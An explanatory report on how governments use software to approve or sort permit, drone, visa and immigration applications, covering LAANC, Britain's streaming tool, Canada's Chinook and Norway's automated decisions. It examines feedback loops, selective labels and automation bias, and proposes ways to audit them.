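Air traffic staff decide in advance how high a drone may safely fly in each square of a map around the airport. If the limit in a square is 200 feet and a pilot asks to fly at 150, software checks for temporary restrictions and sends an approval within seconds. Staff still judge safety, but they do so once for each square instead of once for each flight. FAA's *LAANC USS Performance Rules* (2025) allows map limits to change from day to day, and the private companies that pass on pilots' requests must update their copy of the map at least every 24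 hours.

A commercial pilot who wants to fly at 250 feet in that square needs a decision from an air traffic manager, which can take up to 90 days. Hobby pilots cannot request this through LAANC, according to the FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs*.

FAA's *Supporting Statement A* records that commercial operators made 561,351 requests through LAANC in the 2025 fiscal year and 39,929 through DroneZone, a website where staff review each request. LAANC therefore handled 93 per cent of these requests, but software approved a smaller share, because the LAANC total includes requests that went to a manager.

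The agency forecasts that running LAANC, the automated route, will cost $3.1 million in 2026 for about 839,000 requests, or just under $4 each. It forecasts that DroneZone's staff and software will cost $6.9 million for about 43,000 requests, or $160 each. Some of that gap exists because DroneZone gets the harder cases, and the LAANC figure leaves out the managers' time.

### When an agency does not answer

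If the manager has not answered a LAANC request three hours before the planned flight, the software cancels the request. Many laws on other licences instead grant an application if the authority does not answer in time. Under the EU's Services Directive of 2006, a business that needs a permit to provide a service generally gets it automatically if the authority misses its deadline, unless the member state has an overriding reason for a different rule. In France, two months of silence normally counts as acceptance, though there are many exceptions. Germany applies such a rule only where a specific law provides for it.

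Laws that grant approval by default when an office doesn't decide in time protect applicants from delay, but an application can then be approved without any person or program having looked at it. Suppose an office receives 100 applications a month, one in ten of them unlawful, and can decide only 80. If staff choose those 80 at random, about two unlawful applications a month will be approved by default. Software could reduce that number by putting doubtful applications first, even if officials still made every decision.

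### Approvals by software, refusals by staff

SolarAPP+, LAANC and many travel authorisation systems approve the easy cases automatically and leave most of the others to people. This makes sense because applicants who get a permit have little reason to object that no human granted it, even where national rules on automated decisions also cover approvals. When an agency refuses an application, it usually has to give reasons and a chance to respond. A failed check may also reflect a gap in the data rather than a bad design, and a short conversation can often resolve that.

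The drawback is that wrongful approvals are harder to discover than wrongful refusals. Someone who is wrongly refused a permit will probably complain, but someone who wrongly receives one will not, and neighbours or future tenants may not know about it. Staff who see only the applications that the software did not approve cannot learn how many of its approvals were wrong, which is another case of selective labels.

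Automatic approval is safest where someone checks afterwards. An inspector looks at each solar installation, and air traffic staff can withdraw a drone approval, by telephone if it is urgent. A building inspector may notice on site that a corridor is too narrow, but if the inspector relies on the approved plans, the mistake may be discovered only in a fire.

An agency can also have staff review a random sample of approvals. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. At half an hour each, the checks would take 150 hours, less than 1 per cent of the time SolarAPP+ saved in 2024. An error rate of 1 per cent would still have meant about 370 wrongly approved solar permits that year.

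Responsibility for a mistake usually falls first on the applicant or designer. The FAA's rules, for example, make the operator responsible for the flight. Whether the authority must also pay depends on the country. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a council that had approved defective foundations on the advice of outside engineers was not liable for a homeowner's financial loss. A council that relied on software might use the same defence.

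California law protects public bodies from claims over permits, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Morris v. County of Marin* (1977) that this protection covers only discretionary decisions. Issuing permits by software under fixed rules involves no discretion, so a city that automates its permits may be easier to sue.

Software also blocks applicants, although agencies may not call this a refusal. LAANC cancels unanswered drone requests, SolarAPP+ returns designs that fail a check, and an online form may not let applicants continue if they lack a required document. These applicants may not receive a formal decision that they can appeal. Even when an air traffic manager denies a drone request, any explanation comes from a fixed list, whose default option is to reapply 50 feet lower. To measure how often its software blocks applicants, an agency has to count lapsed and abandoned applications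 as well as refusals.

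## Sorting visa and immigration applications

Immigration agencies, like permit offices, mostly let software approve applications and leave refusals to staff. The table lists four ways they use the software.

| Use | What software decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Travel authorisation | Final approval in clear cases | Britain's ETA, Canada's eTA, the EU's ETIAS |
| Sorting into risk groups | How much scrutiny an application gets | Britain's former streaming tool, Dutch short-stay visas |
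| Approving simple cases | All or part of an approval | Canadian visitor visas, Norwegian citizenship |
| Summaries and recommendations | Nothing, officially | Chinook in Canada, IPIC in Britain |

### Travel authorisations issued by software

Many travellers who need no visa must get an authorisation online before they set off. In Canada, software can make the final decision to approve one, according to *Uses of technology across the department*, a list from the immigration department (IRCC). The software checks whether the applicant meets the requirements for the document (eligibility) and whether something such as a criminal record bars entry (admissibility). It applies rules that officers wrote without a statistical model. The department usually claims only that none of its tools refuses an application or recommends a refusal.

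Britain's Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) works similarly. The Home Office, the interior ministry, introduced it in 2023 and extended it to European visitors in April 2025. Most applicants get an automatic answer within minutes. Travellers cannot appeal against a refusal, but they can apply for a visa, which costs more and takes longer. The United States has required a comparable authorisation, ESTA, since 2009.

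The EU scheduled the launch of its own system, ETIAS, for the last quarter of 2026, followed by at least six months when travellers can still enter without an authorisation. The software is designed to compare each application with police and border databases, and with risk indicators that combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence and occupation. It approves applications that produce no match. Officials examine the rest, and the ETIAS regulation forbids them to refuse anyone automatically because of a risk indicator. If 3 per cent of 30 million applications a year produced a match, officials would have 900,000 to examine, so how well this safeguard works will depend heavily on staffing.

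### Britain's streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a 2017 report by Britain's independent immigration inspectorate (ICIBI), describes it as a series of yes/no questions that led to a green, amber or red label. Officials gave the tool data on known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions, and updated it using intelligence and feedback from the officers who decided applications. Amber and red applications got extra checks, which could include a call to the applicant's supposed employer.

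The tool used nationality as one of its inputs. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged it in court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The campaigners said the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities, and that past refusals helped keep countries on it.

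Counting refusals as adverse events would create a feedback loop much like the one in the urn model of inspections. Suppose visitors from two countries are equally likely to overstay, but only one country is on the list, so officers look harder at its applicants. They refuse 30 per cent of them, compared with 5 per cent from the other country. At the next review of the list, the first country would have six times as many adverse events per applicant and would stay on it.

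Data on actual overstaying would be better, but they cover only people who received a visa, a problem known as selective labels. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* (2026) similarly notes that it is hard to prove that refusals are effective and easier to see where granting visas has led to problems.

The Home Office agreed before the hearing to suspend the tool from 7 August 2020 and to carry out a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The barristers call this the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. No court ruled on the tool, and the Home Office told the BBC that it did not accept Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people".

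In the meantime, officials sorted most applications by individual history, such as previous travel, and left nationality out, HuffPost UK reported. The redesign was due by 30 October 2020, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020). An "interim workflow routing solution" was still in use when inspectors returned in the winter of 2022–23. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations* found that this system appeared to comply with equality law. The visa service handled over 1.29 million visit applications from January to September 2022, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service.

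The current system, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, routes applications by complexity. The Home Office maintains that it is not a decision-making tool, and similarly said that the streaming tool's labels were only a guide. The inspectors agreed in 2026 that the current system makes the work more efficient.

### Nationality as a risk factor

Governments already require visas from some nationalities and not others, and British law lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment by nationality. Overstaying rates also differ between countries, so nationality can improve predictions of who will overstay. But it is a weak guide to what any one person will do. If 2 per cent of visitors from one country overstay and 1 per cent from another, visitors from the first are twice as likely to overstay, but 98 per cent of them still leave on time.

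The Dutch foreign ministry has used risk profiles for short-stay visas since 2015. In April 2023 the newspaper NRC and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports revealed that the profiles used nationality, sex and age, among other data. Applicants with high scores went to an "intensive" track, where they could face more questions and a longer wait. The ministry's own data protection officer had warned in 2022 that the system might discriminate and urged the ministry to stop profiling people this way. The ministry replied that an official decides every application and that the score affects only how closely it is examined.

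Closer scrutiny can itself lead to more refusals, so a higher refusal rate among applicants profiled as risky does not prove that the profiles work. If officials ask one applicant for three months of bank statements and another for none, they will find more gaps in the first file. Applying the intensive checks to a random sample of fast-track applicants would show whether the profiles identify risky applicants.

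In February 2023 the appeal court in The Hague barred the Dutch border police from using ethnicity, even as one factor among several, to select travellers for certain immigration checks. The ruling does not cover visas, where the authorities must consider nationality. The AI Act's requirements for visa systems do not apply yet.

### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's system for visitor visas makes part of the decision itself. IRCC introduced it for applicants from China and India in 2018 and for the rest of the world in January 2022, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister.

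Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* draws on government documents to describe the two sets of rules that the model for China used. The Beijing visa office wrote the first set using statistics and experience. A program created the second by searching old applications for combinations of characteristics that reliably led to approval or refusal. If 990 of 1,000 past applicants with a certain combination received a visa, a rule based on that combination has a confidence of 99 per cent. The department can decide how high this figure must be before software approves anyone.

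If an application meets the rules, software approves its eligibility. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision, and may reconsider eligibility if new information comes up. Officers assess all other applications in full.

Like a model trained on inspection records, the program can copy the habits of the officers whose decisions it learns from. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that government reviewers endorsed retraining the model every three months. This could create a feedback loop if the model's own approvals count as successes. The department could guard against this by giving officers a random sample of the applications the model would have approved, without telling them which applications are in the sample.

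The reviewers also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept its decision tree because it is easier to explain. However, officers do not see the rules or the system's analysis, and the published impact assessment gives applicants little detail about which characteristics matter. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate but its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

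Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts from immigration forums on Reddit. In one post, a traveller says an officer refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour layover, citing insufficient funds, although the friend had declared C$1,500 for the stop. Other users tried to work out the hidden criteria from each other's cases. The posts show how little applicants understand about refusals, but they do not show that the triage system caused any. Only about 5 per cent of the posts (roughly 160) were specifically about visitor visas, and people with straightforward approvals have less reason to post.

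### Chinook and the Canadian courts

Chinook is a spreadsheet tool that IRCC developed in 2018 to cope with rising numbers of temporary residence applications. It shows information from many applications on one screen and offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. Officers see a message saying that the tool does not replace reading the documents. The department says that Chinook does not use AI or make recommendations.

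Applicants have mostly failed to persuade judges that Chinook is unfair in itself. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* records that in *Haghshenas* (2023) the court held that the use of AI was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance". Later rulings required "clear evidence" that the tool had affected the result, according to Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*. In *Luk* (2024), the court held more generally that using algorithms to process applications does not in itself breach procedural fairness.

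Applicants have done better by challenging the reasons for a refusal. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes two study-permit cases from 2023. In *Safarian*, the judge set aside a refusal that consisted largely of standard phrases and made no logical sense. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. The judge warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, but did not find that Chinook had caused the error.

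The most detailed ruling is *Mehrara*, in which the Federal Court (2024) reviewed the refusal of an Iranian woman's application to study management in Canada. The officer doubted that her plans made sense, even though she had explained how the course would help her run a production business. The judge set the refusal aside for poor reasoning but found no evidence that Chinook had restricted the officer's judgement.

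The judge also noted that the department deletes all material Chinook generates every day, and said this "may not reflect best practice", particularly where the file contains a risk indicator. The department has therefore destroyed much of the evidence by the time applicants have to show clearly how the tool affected a decision. Keeping the spreadsheets until the time limit for a court challenge has passed would solve most of the problem.

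Some lawyers rely on indirect evidence instead. Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about refusal reasons that had the same timestamp as the processing of the application, and questioned whether anyone had reviewed the file. An officer may have read the application earlier and saved everything at once, so the timestamp alone proves little. A log of which documents the officer opened, and for how long, would be much better evidence.

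The risk indicators come from a separate fraud tool, introduced in 2023, which looks for patterns in confirmed fraud cases and compares them with new applications. A specialist unit decides whether to investigate a match, and the deciding officer normally sees only the result of that investigation. The department says this is meant to stop officers refusing people simply because a system flagged them. The design is sensible because the officer receives a finding about a particular document instead of a vague warning about the applicant.

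Software that writes summaries carries the further risk that a summary is wrong. In 2025 the Home Office published an evaluation of a language model that summarised British asylum interviews. The model saved officers an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot. An officer who rereads the whole interview to catch such errors loses much of the time saved.

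### Fully automated decisions in Norway

Norway's immigration directorate, UDI, goes further than Canada and lets software decide some cases alone. UDI automated 37 per cent of citizenship cases in 2025, down from 39 per cent the year before, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*. *Forslag om endringer i statsborgerloven og statsborgerforskriften*, a consultation paper from the responsible ministry, Arbeids- og inkluderingsdepartementet, puts the fully automated share at about 30 per cent. The two sources may cover different periods or types of case.

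The share of applications decided by software fell partly because software could decide fewer applications from Syrians, who make up a large part of the caseload. The share rose for citizens of the European Economic Area after a new instruction on how to interpret one section of the law. Two applicants who both qualify may therefore wait very different lengths of time, depending on how easily a computer can check their records.

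The ministry wants to rewrite the law so that software can check more of its requirements. Applicants now generally need eight years' residence within the past 11. The proposal would require continuous residence and count any calendar year in which the applicant spent at least six months in Norway. A program can check this easily, but the change could exclude people who qualify today despite a gap in their residence. The ministry would also let the police, diplomatic missions and the immigration appeals board issue fully automated decisions, which only UDI may do at present.

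Automation has been most extensive for Ukrainians who fled the war. By January 2023 software was processing around 90 per cent of first-time applications for collective protection, according to the EUAA, the EU's asylum agency. The system later renewed permits without requiring applicants to do anything. These applications are suited to automation because eligibility depends mostly on who the applicants are and where they lived, and officials rarely need to assess their individual stories.

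In July 2025 UDI also began automating decisions on applications from Ukrainians for financial support to move home. Software decided 33 per cent of the applications received in the second half of the year, and the average processing time fell from about 16 weeks to 9.5 during 2025. Officers made all the refusals, to reduce the risk of harm from errors. UDI found that staff time per decision fell by 35 per cent in its automated services between 2018 and 2024, compared with 14 per cent in services with little automation. The gap suggests that automation saved staff time, although UDI probably automated the services with the simplest cases first.

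### Choosing whom to remove

Agencies also use software to find people who may have to leave. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 describe a British tool called IPIC, which recommends immigration cases for enforcement action. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The Home Office says the tool follows fixed rules and a person reviews every recommendation. Even so, a busy official can save time by accepting. Requiring a short explanation either way, or at least for a random sample of acceptances, would remove this incentive.

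In the United States, immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database in spring 2025 and got roughly 6,400 matches. They then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status. A match did not show that a student had done anything that justified losing their status, and some of these students had only minor traffic offences or charges that prosecutors had dropped. After more than 100 lawsuits, the government restored the records in late April.

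AI's role in American visa revocations is less clear. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search student visa holders' social media for apparent support for Hamas. In a trial that July, however, an official testified that his team had looked into more than 5,000 people listed on Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. A federal judge ruled in September that the policy of targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech was unconstitutional. By January 2026 the State Department had counted more than 100,000 visa revocations of all kinds in a year, but that total does not separate out those that began with a software match.

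### How labels and queues affect refusals

The British inspectors' 2017 report allows a partial test of the claim that people, not software, decide refusals. The table covers visit visas decided in Croydon, south London, in January and February 2017. The last column assumes a 7.4-hour working day.

| Label | Applications | Refused | Daily target per officer | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
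| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 | 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 | 18 minutes |

Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. This could be because the tool predicted risk well or because the label influenced the officers. Officers did not follow the label blindly, since they granted almost half of the red applications. For settlement visas, they granted a higher share of red applications (72 per cent) than of amber ones (62.5 per cent).

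Working conditions still encouraged officers to agree with the label. Managers did not have to review a decision that matched it, except in general quality checks. When inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to use the label to justify them. Officers also had little time, and those in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day during one busy period, or just over three minutes each. ICIBI warned that targets for the number of decisions could worsen confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports the label. Confirmation bias is closely related to the automation bias found in experiments.

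When one question temporarily disappeared from the tool, some applications that would normally have been green came out amber, which gave Croydon a chance to measure the label's effect. If officers refused these applications more often than similar green ones, the label or the extra checks must have made the difference. The inspectors mention only the additional work. The Home Office was collecting little evidence of this kind. ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* found that the department had not systematically compared the quality of decisions before and after moving visa work to fewer centres.

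The Home Office could have run a simple test by hiding the label on a random half of Croydon's red applications and giving officers the same time for both halves. With 6,421 applications, two months would have been enough to estimate the label's effect on the refusal rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Varying the time limit separately would have shown how much the targets mattered.

Canada hides the system's analysis from its officers, which should reduce this problem. But an officer who receives an application whose eligibility is still undecided can infer that the system did not approve it. The department trains officers not to treat this as a recommendation to refuse, according to a government answer published by openparliament.ca (2024).

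Outcomes would be unequal even if officers were neutral. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 applicants who deserve a visa, and officers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of those they assess in full.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility approved by software | 600 | 200 |
| Assessed in full by officers | 400 | 800 |
| Wrongly refused | 20 | 40 |

Deserving applicants from country B are twice as likely to be refused, although the software has refused nobody and officers have treated everyone alike. This is because the software approves more applicants from country A, who then avoid the risk of an officer refusing them by mistake. Software could widen or narrow the gap, depending on which applications it approves.

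IRCC argues in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that automation speeds up routine cases and gives officers more time for complex ones. Fixed rules also treat identical applications identically, which a large group of officers cannot guarantee. The department is expanding the approach to study-permit extensions, which took an average of 162 days when Immigration News Canada (2025) reported on the plan. If officers spend the time saved on difficult applications, they may make fewer mistakes, and applicants from country B would benefit too.

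Whether this happens can be measured. IRCC's *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023) responds to a recommendation that the department check whether its automated tools lead to unequal waiting times. To answer more fully, the department would have to publish, for each nationality, the share of applications that software approves, the waiting time and refusal rate for the rest, and how often a second officer reviewing a random sample of refusals would have granted the visa.
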